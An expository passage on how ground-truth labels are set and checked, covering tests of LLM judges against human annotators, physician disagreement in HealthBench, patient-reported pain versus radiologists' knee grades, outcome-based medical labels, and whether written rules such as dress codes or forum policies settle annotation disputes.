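People don't match gold labels perfectly either. If a judge agrees with the majority on 80% of comments, that may be poor or excellent, depending on how often a typical annotator does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes asking instead whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its own members does.

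The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows for tasks with fixed categories.

1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
2. Calculate the proportion of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the model.
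3. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly greater than the person's minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

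For the troll comment, three annotators answered "toxic" and two "not toxic". Setting aside one of the three leaves the other four evenly split, so the model ties with that person whatever it answers. Setting aside one of the two leaves three "toxic" answers and one "not toxic". A model that answers "toxic" then beats that person by three matches to one, and a model that answers "not toxic" ties. The model therefore can't lose to any annotator on this comment, but it can beat one only by giving the majority answer.

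Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority answer does at least as well as every annotator on every item. The majority vote is therefore an ideal judge by this test, so the test has the same problem as forced choice. In the 66/34 example, the ideal judge's yes or no would depend on the habits of people who accept both answers.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for features of colour, but the models struggled with shape. The test is harder to pass when annotators disagree a lot, which Calderon and colleagues think may be useful because it can alert researchers to unclear guidelines or a subjective task. For subjective tasks, they propose modifying the test to give more emphasis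 to minority opinions, and call for other methods to assess whether a judge can represent a range of views.

In a successor, *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove the requirement that the same annotators label every item. They repeatedly draw a small panel of human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check that disagreement within the panel doesn't rise by more than a set limit, 10% by default. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model.

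Trying many prompts makes it easier to find one that passes. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the original test for 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed. The study describes its use of the best combinations as an upper bound. A developer who selects the best combination this way should check it again on new items.

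Omar and colleagues present their test as a check on whether a model preserves the signal that annotators share, and they warn that a model can pass even if its judgements differ from those of a smaller group. They suggest running the test separately within each group when researchers want to represent different perspectives. This could reveal, for example, that a model reflects young raters' judgements but not older raters'. It wouldn't help much with the 40% of raters who accept both answers, because their division is within each person, not between groups. Finding that division requires a different question, such as the response-set question.

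### Objections to response sets

Response sets may take more work to collect. With many options, raters have to consider each one separately, and the number of possible sets grows quickly. A five-point scale has 31 non-empty sets, too many to estimate from the eight ratings per summary in one dataset, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced that scale to two categories. But they argue that a yes-or-no question may become easier when raters don't have to choose between two acceptable answers. Developers also don't need response sets for every item. In the simulations, at most 200 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate how people convert response sets into forced choices, and a judge selected with that estimate did almost as well as one selected with complete information.

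Better instructions could save more ratings. In separate experiments with artificial data, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one. But writing those instructions takes work, which the experiments didn't account for.

Response sets might also encourage evasion. A tired or cautious rater could tick both boxes to avoid a hard decision. Each evasive "both" from someone who would otherwise have answered "not toxic" increases the apparent number of people who accept "toxic". In the artificial-data experiments, errors distorted prevalence estimates most when they favoured the option being counted, as these would. Guerdan and colleagues don't test whether raters evade in this way.

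Forced choice doesn't remove evasion, though. A tired rater still has to pick something, and developers can't tell an arbitrary "no" from a considered one. With response sets, they can at least look for evasion by including some comments with obvious answers and seeing who still ticks both, or by asking for a short reason for each answer, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. Reasons would also help clarify what a rater means by "both". One rater may think "toxic" fits the comment on one legitimate reading but not on another, while another may think there is a single right answer but not know which it is. Only the first has judged the item indeterminate, and an extra option for "I can't tell" would distinguish the two.

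The hardest objection to answer is that response sets don't determine what a platform should do. In the first example, 70% of raters accept "toxic" and 70% accept "not toxic". The comment would be deleted under a rule that removes whatever at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, but published under a rule that keeps whatever at least half could reasonably call not toxic. The ratings give no reason to prefer either rule.

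Guerdan and colleagues accept this and describe the cut-off as a policy decision. Majority vote also has a cut-off, but it is less visible and applies to a number that mixes people's views with how they choose when both answers seem reasonable. The same 50% rule would therefore delete the comment when yes gets 66% and publish it when yes gets 34%. With response sets, the platform has to decide openly what to do when many people find both yes and no reasonable, and it can weigh the harm of each mistake. A forum for children might delete such comments, while a forum for political argument might keep them. Either policy also depends on whose ratings are used to calculate the 70% and how they are weighted.

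## Medical labels: physicians' grades, patients' reports and treatment outcomes

Many medical datasets record somebody's judgement of a scan, a symptom or a piece of advice, and these judgements vary, as toxicity ratings do. They can vary even when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a tumour is malignant. A medical label could be correct because a qualified expert gave it, because it matches what the patient reports, or because it matches what later happens to the patient. These standards can give different labels for the same case.

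### How physicians grade answers in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer questions about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, one of which is that it contains no factually incorrect information. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones an answer meets.

OpenAI checked the judge by asking physicians to grade answers too. A physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion "met" or "not met". A group of physicians had already agreed that the criterion suited the conversation, but no group decided whether a particular answer met it.

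In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades, which 186 physicians gave across 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two people who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.36.

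To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted the model

grade = average + physician*ⱼ* + criterion*ₖ* + remainder.

The physician term measures how lenient each physician is overall, and the criterion term measures how easy each criterion is to meet. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in grades and criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% that neither term explained.

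Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole remainder as noise in physicians' judgements, but their model has no term for the quality of the individual answer. The remainder therefore also includes the difference between two answers when physicians agree that one meets a criterion and the other fails it. Their figures allow a rough correction. If every case had two graders, as 94.1% do, a disagreement rate of 22.5% would imply a variance within cases of 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125, or 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. Differences in physicians' leniency account for 2.4 percentage points of that 62%.

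| Source of variation in grades | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some answers are better than others, and the graders agree | about 22% |
| Physicians disagree about the same answer, beyond differences in leniency | about 60% |

The small physician share doesn't mean that physicians are interchangeable. Two physicians who each fail a quarter of all answers are equally lenient, even if they never fail the same answer.

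Most of the obvious explanations did not account for the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other. Physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed about as often as those who graded outside it, but this test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received.

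Missing information did make a difference. For some conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether there was any uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

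The odds ratio divides the odds of a dispute in a given row by the odds in the first row, so 2.55 is roughly (0.28 / 0.72) divided by (0.132 / 0.868).

Genuine ambiguity had no effect, probably because the physicians were grading answers, and they can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even when the medical question is unsettled. If nobody knows which of two treatments works better, for example, two physicians can still agree that an answer stated this. But if a patient doesn't mention their age, the physicians may disagree about whether the answer should have included a question about it. Among the seven groups of criteria, those about seeking context produced the most disagreement (30.0%) and those about hedging the least (19.2%). Still, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Conversations that lack context may also differ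 in other ways, so supplying the missing details might not halve the disagreement.

### The claim of a structural ceiling

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas think the physicians' disagreement limits the model's score. They call this limit "largely structural" because they think better criteria and fuller conversations would remove only a little of the disagreement.

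The data can't establish this, as they partly acknowledge. Suppose that physicians split evenly over whether an answer meets a criterion. Any of these could be true:

- Half of them would always say "met" and the other half "not met", because they hold different views about good care.
- Each of them would say "met" on half of all occasions, depending on how tired or attentive they were.
- The answer clearly meets the criterion, and half of them reliably overlook the relevant sentence.

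Two graders chosen at random would disagree half the time in all three situations. Asking the same physicians again would distinguish the second from the others, and asking for their reasons might distinguish the first from the third. But no physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own verdict in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but have no data to check this. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 graded a set of HealthBench answers again on another day, some individual comparisons changed but the overall results were stable.

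An automated judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another. If 80% of physicians would mark an answer "met", two of them chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always marks it "met" agrees with 80% of them. In practice, automated judges don't always reach the physicians' level. In a small check on 52 HealthBench conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for automated judges against physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another.

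Some of the disagreement may also come from incomplete grading criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who graded the same answers to Chinese medical questions. The answers that divided them most were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital. Some of those disputes might disappear if the criteria stated whether an implicit warning is enough. Adding graders is less informative. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating resolved 91.6% of 2,770 answers on which the earlier ratings had been inconclusive, but another vote can break a tie without showing which side was right.

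### What experts have authority over

Physicians' grades are more conclusive for some criteria than for others. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, accept that people are the ultimate judges of qualities such as empathy, but object that researchers also treat clinicians' opinions as the truth about matters of fact. They re-examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 had graded whether an answer was factually accurate.

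| | Both clinicians said yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 said yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 said no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The clinicians disagreed on 1,258 cases, about a quarter of the total. A few of these may have no correct label, for example because one reader accepts a simplification that another calls false. But an answer usually either contains a factual error or doesn't, so in most of the disagreements one of the clinicians was probably wrong.

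The table also doesn't show how accurate any of the graders were. Kaul and Khurshid suppose that all three graders were right whenever they agreed, which they did in 66.2% of cases. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the other cases, its accuracy was 66.2% and the clinicians' was about 88%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy was 100% and theirs was 78.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but both fit the same grades. A model can therefore agree with clinicians as well as they agree with one another while being much less or much more accurate than they are.

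On questions of fact, physicians' grades are good evidence because their training makes those grades more likely to be right, but physicians don't make a grade right by giving it.

Kaul and Khurshid also doubt that grading draws on everything physicians know. In HealthBench Professional, a related test, they found that about 86% of the criteria concerning clinical facts or decisions rested on a passage in a guideline or similar document. In practice, physicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts defer to documents when they judge in the abstract. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because a physician may agree with a guideline independently, and some departures from guidelines in practice are bad care.

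### Patients' reports of pain

Radiologists often grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, based on the damage they see on an X-ray. The grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with little visible damage are in severe pain, and Black patients in the United States report more pain than others with the same grade. One explanation is that stress or other factors outside the knee make their pain worse. Another is that the scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some of the damage inside the knee.

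Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley used machine learning to compare these explanations. The team had X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had also completed a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, which gave each knee a score from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (none).

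1. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray. They used 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. The network also learned to predict radiologists' findings, which steered it towards medically meaningful features. It received no information about race or income except whatever the image itself might reveal.
2. They ran it on X-rays of the other 1,295 patients, 16% of whom were Black.
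3. For those patients, they fitted the equation pain score = *a* + *b* × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + *c* × severity. Here *b* is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe. They fitted it once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction, then did the same for income and education.

| Gap in pain score by | No adjustment | After adjusting for the radiologists' grade | After adjusting for the network's prediction |
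|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 points | 9.7 (9% of the gap explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Income | 4.2 points | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Education | 5.3 points | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The estimates for race are imprecise, but their 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The network's predictions also tracked pain within racial groups, so it was probably not just recognising race and predicting more pain for Black patients. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network explained much less of the racial gap.

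*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends reported pain as a training target, because training a model to copy clinicians limits it to their current performance. But it overstates the knee model's result by saying that the model eliminated racial disparities, when 57% of the gap remained. Jure Leskovec, a member of the team, told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee", but Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the study provides no causal explanation for this. Heavy manual work, for example, might wear down the knee in a recognisable way and also cause back trouble that makes knee pain harder to bear. The X-ray would then predict pain that partly originates elsewhere. The researchers couldn't determine which features the network used, and its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between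 observations, compared with 10% for the grade.

Using reported pain as the label relies on what philosophers call first-person authority, the special standing people have to say what they are experiencing. A radiologist who sees a healthy joint can doubt that it is causing a patient's pain, but can't tell a sincere patient that they aren't in pain. Kelli Allen, a rheumatology researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told The Science Writer that self-reports are "always going to be the best way to measure pain" (*A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*).

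This authority covers only whether something hurts and how it feels, not which tissue is responsible or whether surgery would help. It also weakens when people have to remember and summarise, as the questionnaire required, because they can forget a bad week. Two people who give the same score may not be in equal pain. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* calls self-report the current gold standard but notes that it depends on a patient's ability to communicate and that caregivers can influence it. First-person authority also differs from the claim that lived experience makes people experts on whether a comment is offensive, because a comment isn't a state of the reader.

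One objection to the knee study is that the network and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade measure different things. The grade is meant to record visible damage, while the network estimates how much pain people with similar X-rays report. A radiologist who assigns grade 1 to a painful knee may have applied the scale correctly. In that case the network hasn't corrected a mistake, and 43% and 9% are not scores on the same test.

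The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify how doctors use the grade. Patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement, so the grade affects whose pain surgeons treat. If it misses damage that causes pain, it is a poor basis for that decision even when radiologists apply it correctly. The researchers simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the grade with the network's measure doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

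However, if doctors want to know how much pain a patient has, they can ask, and it would be absurd to overrule the answer because the network predicted less pain. The prediction is useful only as a clue to how much of the pain comes from something visible in the joint, and a surgeon can't tell from that whether an operation would relieve the pain.

### What happens to patients

Kaul and Khurshid argue that developers of medical AI should train and test models much more on records of the treatments real patients received and what happened to them afterwards. Doctors learn partly by watching patients respond to treatment, while most medical language models learn from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Even doctors have a limited view, because they never see how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

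One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples is a 28-year-old woman who went to hospital nine times in a year with inflammation of the pancreas. She had a variant of a gene involved in cystic fibrosis, and the inflammation resolved after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question about whether the drug would help. They gave it to Google's Gemini with the drug's official product label, using the checks researchers had used to verify another medical benchmark. Gemini confirmed the answer "ineffective", because the label didn't list her variant. When they added the published report of her case, it chose "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose illness seemed to come from alcohol, so the report hadn't simply led it to answer "effective" for every patient. Product labels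 regulate what manufacturers may claim, and don't cover every use that might help a patient.

The example also shows that one outcome proves little. The woman improved after taking the drug, but she might have improved anyway. The biological evidence and the case together make "effective, with low certainty" a reasonable answer, and somebody had to judge how much weight to give each.

Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 studies that evaluated language models on treatment decisions, drawn from 4,609 clinical evaluations in a recent review. About 89% of the 789 relied on guidelines or human opinion, and only 16 provided a reusable test of treatment based on real outcomes.

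Using outcomes has its own problems, including confounding, which occurs when something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the result. For example, a drug might raise the chance of recovery by ten percentage points for everyone, from 40% to 50% for severely ill patients and from 80% to 90% for mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severely ill patients and 10 of 100 mildly ill ones. Among those who take it, 45 + 9 = 54 out of 100 recover. Among those who don't, 4 + 72 = 76 out of 100 recover. Even though every recorded outcome is accurate, a model trained on these records without information about severity could estimate that the drug lowers the chance of recovery.

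Randomised trials deal with this by assigning treatment at random, and Kaul and Khurshid want developers to test models on the results of past trials. They accept that trials can be too small, lose participants or exclude patients unlike those in the study, but argue that researchers can use a trial's design to correct for such biases. Trials also measure average effects. A ten-point improvement could mean that the drug helped 10 patients in 100 and harmed none, or that it helped 30 and harmed 20. Kaul and Khurshid reply that data on individual participants can support conclusions about subgroups and, under stronger assumptions, about individuals. Even so, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so nobody can simply look up the correct label for "this drug will help this patient".

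Some outcome labels also take years to collect. By the time researchers know five-year survival, doctors may be using other treatments. Researchers can use earlier measurements instead, such as a blood test or the number of tumours a scan detects, but these can mislead. Kaul and Khurshid point out that trials found several kinds of cancer screening less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Finding more abnormalities helps patients only if some of them would have caused harm and treatment can prevent it.

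Someone also has to choose which outcomes count. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether to accept a risky operation to walk without pain, even when outcome data show the likely results of each choice. Health economists combine length and quality of life into a single number, but the weights they use are value judgements.

### Constructed labels and wrong answers

X-ray grades, pain scores and trial results all depend on decisions that people make in advance. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) argues that the same is true of every ground truth. Somebody decides whom or what to observe, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them, and different decisions produce different labels.

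In a well-known mushroom dataset, the makers put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" category. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then merged the types into five, and a new model was right 92% of the time. Which set of categories is right depends on the purpose, such as finding a safe place to land a rover. Högberg and colleagues therefore propose "situated reliability", the idea that a dataset is reliable only for particular uses and settings.

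A label can be wrong even if the making of ground truths is, as they describe it, "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective". People chose what the mushroom categories mean, but not what happens to someone who eats a death cap, so labelling it "edible" would be false. If a species of unknown edibility is labelled "poisonous" and turns out to be harmless, the label was false as a statement about its chemistry, though it may have been sensible advice. Högberg and colleagues also seem to need this distinction between what a label means and whether it is true, because they warn that unclear annotation in dermatology can lead developers to overestimate a system's accuracy and put patients at risk. Nobody could overestimate accuracy if every label were equally good.

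Högberg and colleagues argue against seeing datasets as the best available records of natural facts, because other choices would have produced another dataset. That is true, but it doesn't show that the two would be equally accurate. They also object to treating an expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that neutrally records what is there, because experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts. This refutes the oracle view but only weakens the sensor view, because an unreliable thermometer still measures a real temperature. Finally, they deny that more data would remove the dependence on human choices. More data can reduce mistakes, but people would still have to choose whether a knee label should describe damage or pain.

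Their main practical proposal is to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, as could be done with the knee X-rays.

| Label | Question it answers | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's grade | How much damage does the scale find in this image? | The radiologist overlooks a bone spur |
| Patient's pain score | How much has this knee hurt? | The patient forgets a bad week or misreads the scale |
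| Change in pain after surgery | Did the pain decrease? | The clinic records the wrong knee |

Even if the last label is accurate, it doesn't prove that the operation worked, because some patients would have improved without surgery.

Högberg and colleagues concede that such comparisons take extra work, but argue that using an unsuitable model may be worse. In the knee study, the patients' records already contained both grades and pain scores, so comparing the two required no new labels. Finding out whether the network identifies people who benefit from surgery would require following patients after their operations, ideally in a randomised trial.

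## Dress codes and forum rules: whether a written rule settles the label

A dog can be large or badly groomed without any rule about dogs, but it can break a building's pet policy only if the building has one. Once the policy exists, the label "violation" can be correct or incorrect, even if the policy is silly. This is stipulated correctness, in which someone with the power to set a standard writes it down and the correct label follows from it. If a written rule were enough to settle the label, developers could end much of the disagreement about toxic comments by writing longer instructions.

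### Asking for opinions or for the application of a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of running an annotation project. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own beliefs, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a single belief, set out in the guidelines, instead of their own. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Many projects choose neither, and their labels don't show the range of opinion or apply one standard consistently.

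To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues took 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, and each group labelled every post as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
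| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Average agreement is the probability that two people in a group gave a post the same label, and Fleiss' kappa adjusts this for agreement expected by chance. If 17 of the 20 people had agreed on the label for each post, average agreement would have been about 73%. With 19 of 20, it would have been 90%.

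The control group read a definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. They agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions did, presumably because each of them still had to decide what "abusive" means. So the detailed guidelines raised agreement, rather than the request for an objective judgement.

The people in the prescriptive group could still have misread the guidelines in the same way, but anyone can check their labels against the text. When two of them disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the project's managers can reread the text to find out which. Two people asked for their personal feelings may give different answers and both be correct.

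### Feature labels and violation labels

An obvious way to automate a rule is to have people record the facts and a computer apply the rule to them. If a dress code bans short skirts, annotators can record which photos show a short skirt, and a computer can mark those photos as violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the rule was broken. They wrote four rules, each with three forbidden features, any one of which broke the rule.

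| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations implied by feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
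| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In one condition, participants answered a yes-or-no question about each feature and never saw the rule. A yes to any feature counted as a violation. In the other condition, participants read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

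The answers about features are feature labels, and the answers about the rule are violation labels. Balagopalan and colleagues call the first "descriptive" and the second "normative", but they use "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. Annotators in Balagopalan's descriptive condition report what is in the photo or comment, whereas descriptive annotators in Röttger's hate-speech experiment give a personal opinion. Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, because neither involves asking annotators directly whether a post violates a policy.

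Feature labels implied more violations than direct judgments did in all four settings. The proportions should have been about the same if judging a violation only meant finding a feature and applying the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two conditions differed significantly for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with the other two settings in between. The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself, because the test could flag up to 5% of items by chance. But the average gap across all the comments was too consistent to be chance. Differences were more common among disputed items, reaching 63% for meals on which at least a fifth of the feature labels differed from the majority. The researchers had selected items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so these figures don't show how often the problem would affect ordinary school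 lunches.

To test whether people who read the rule labelled differently only because they knew more about the situation, the researchers gave a third group the feature questions with added context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, or that meals should be healthy and wholesome. This group's labels still differed from the violation labels. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, it increased the proportion of items whose feature labels differed significantly from the violation labels from about 4% to 10%.

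Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them on new items with violation labels. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations that people had not found. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise (wrong labels) or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger language model improved it by 2.1%.

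This test uses the violation labels as the correct answers, which favours models trained on them. It shows that feature labels are a poor substitute for violation labels if the aim is to predict people's verdicts, but it doesn't show that those verdicts are correct under the rule.

### Why people found fewer violations

Part of the gap could arise because three questions give people more chances to make a mistake than one. Suppose people wrongly report an absent feature 10% of the time. With three independent questions about a harmless item, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single question about the rule might produce a wrong yes only 10% of the time. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people who read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

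Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people attach different costs to mistakes. Misdescribing a skirt harms nobody, but wrongly finding a violation could harm the person wearing it. If *p* is the probability that the skirt counts as short, *a* is the cost of a wrongful finding and *b* is the cost of missing a violation, it is better to find a violation only when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

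If wrongly finding a violation is as bad as missing one, the threshold for finding a violation is 50% confidence. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Someone who is 60% sure that a skirt is short would then answer yes to "short skirt" and no to "violation". This fits the researchers' observation that participants gave close cases the benefit of the doubt.

The pattern across settings fits less well. Meals had the highest proportion of items that differed significantly, even though wrongly rejecting a plate of food seems less serious than wrongly accusing someone of breaking a dress code. The comparison isn't decisive, because sugar content or a "full serving" may be especially hard to judge from a photo.

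It's also possible that judging a violation doesn't divide into a fact and a rule, because people interpret the rule's words according to its purpose. Someone listing a shirt's features would count a small logo as an image, but someone enforcing an office dress code may not. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) provides evidence that people reason this way. The study asked 115 people whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers.

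| Customer | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Brings an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| Brings a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Brings a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Has dinner with colleagues | No | No |

A rule's wording and its purpose both affected people's answers, and those of the language models that Nunes and colleagues tested. Purpose can therefore remove violations, as with the guide dog, or add them, as with the monkey. Balagopalan and colleagues had chosen items that arguably contained a forbidden feature, which left more room to remove violations than to add them.

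This explanation doesn't easily account for the added-context condition, where participants knew roughly what the rule was for and their labels still differed. Knowing the purpose may have less effect on someone who isn't responsible for a verdict. The experiment can't separate this from the explanation based on consequences, but a follow-up could ask participants how sure they are about each feature and tell some of them that a violation has no consequences.

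If people only want stronger evidence before they find a violation, a developer might keep the feature labels and require, say, 75% of annotators to report a feature instead of half. But if people make exceptions for logos and guide dogs, a higher threshold won't reproduce their judgements, because annotators may all agree that the logo or dog is there.

### No vehicles in the park

The dress code's wording prohibits any image, so an annotator who makes an exception for a logo has labelled the photo incorrectly if the rule is read literally, but may be right if it is read according to its purpose. Legal philosophers have debated this problem since the 1950s, often using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

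A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, called this open texture. A rule's wording settles a core of clear cases, but somewhere beyond them it no longer settles whether the rule applies. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove the problem, because rule-makers can't foresee every case and haven't fully decided what they want until they meet the unforeseen ones. The people who banned cars chose a quiet park over drivers' convenience, but they may never have considered whether quiet also matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car.

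Whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to make that choice. Instructions for interpreting the rule can make these choices less frequent, but they too use general words that need interpreting. If the park defines a vehicle as "motorised transport", the definition excludes the bicycle but raises a new question about whether mobility scooters count.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a military truck in perfect working order that patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller doubted that the rule should keep it out of the park. Schauer thinks the dispute is partly about how strictly a legal system should follow the wording of its rules, and that different systems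 can reasonably give different answers. An annotation project has the same choice. If its guidelines don't tell annotators whether to follow the wording or the purpose when the two conflict, either label can be reasonable.

Applying a rule's wording rigidly makes labels predictable but sometimes absurd. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content on 24 Reddit forums. On one forum, a bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment about people being "entrenched in education" because its filter matched the letters "tren".

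Moderators took conflicting actions in cases that accounted for 13.5% of the decisions. A bot was involved in almost half of these cases, typically by removing a comment that a person then restored. Where moderators or bots gave a reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, while breaches of formatting rules were mostly undisputed. This is what we would expect from open texture, since anyone can count the characters in a title, but a moderator has to judge intent to identify trolling. The forums volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the overall rate of disputes may be lower elsewhere.

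In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts under a policy on the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently and agreed well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.81. When the team had AI models apply the policy, adding detailed rules and exceptions to the short definitions roughly halved the proportion of posts the models flagged, so the extra text settled many cases.

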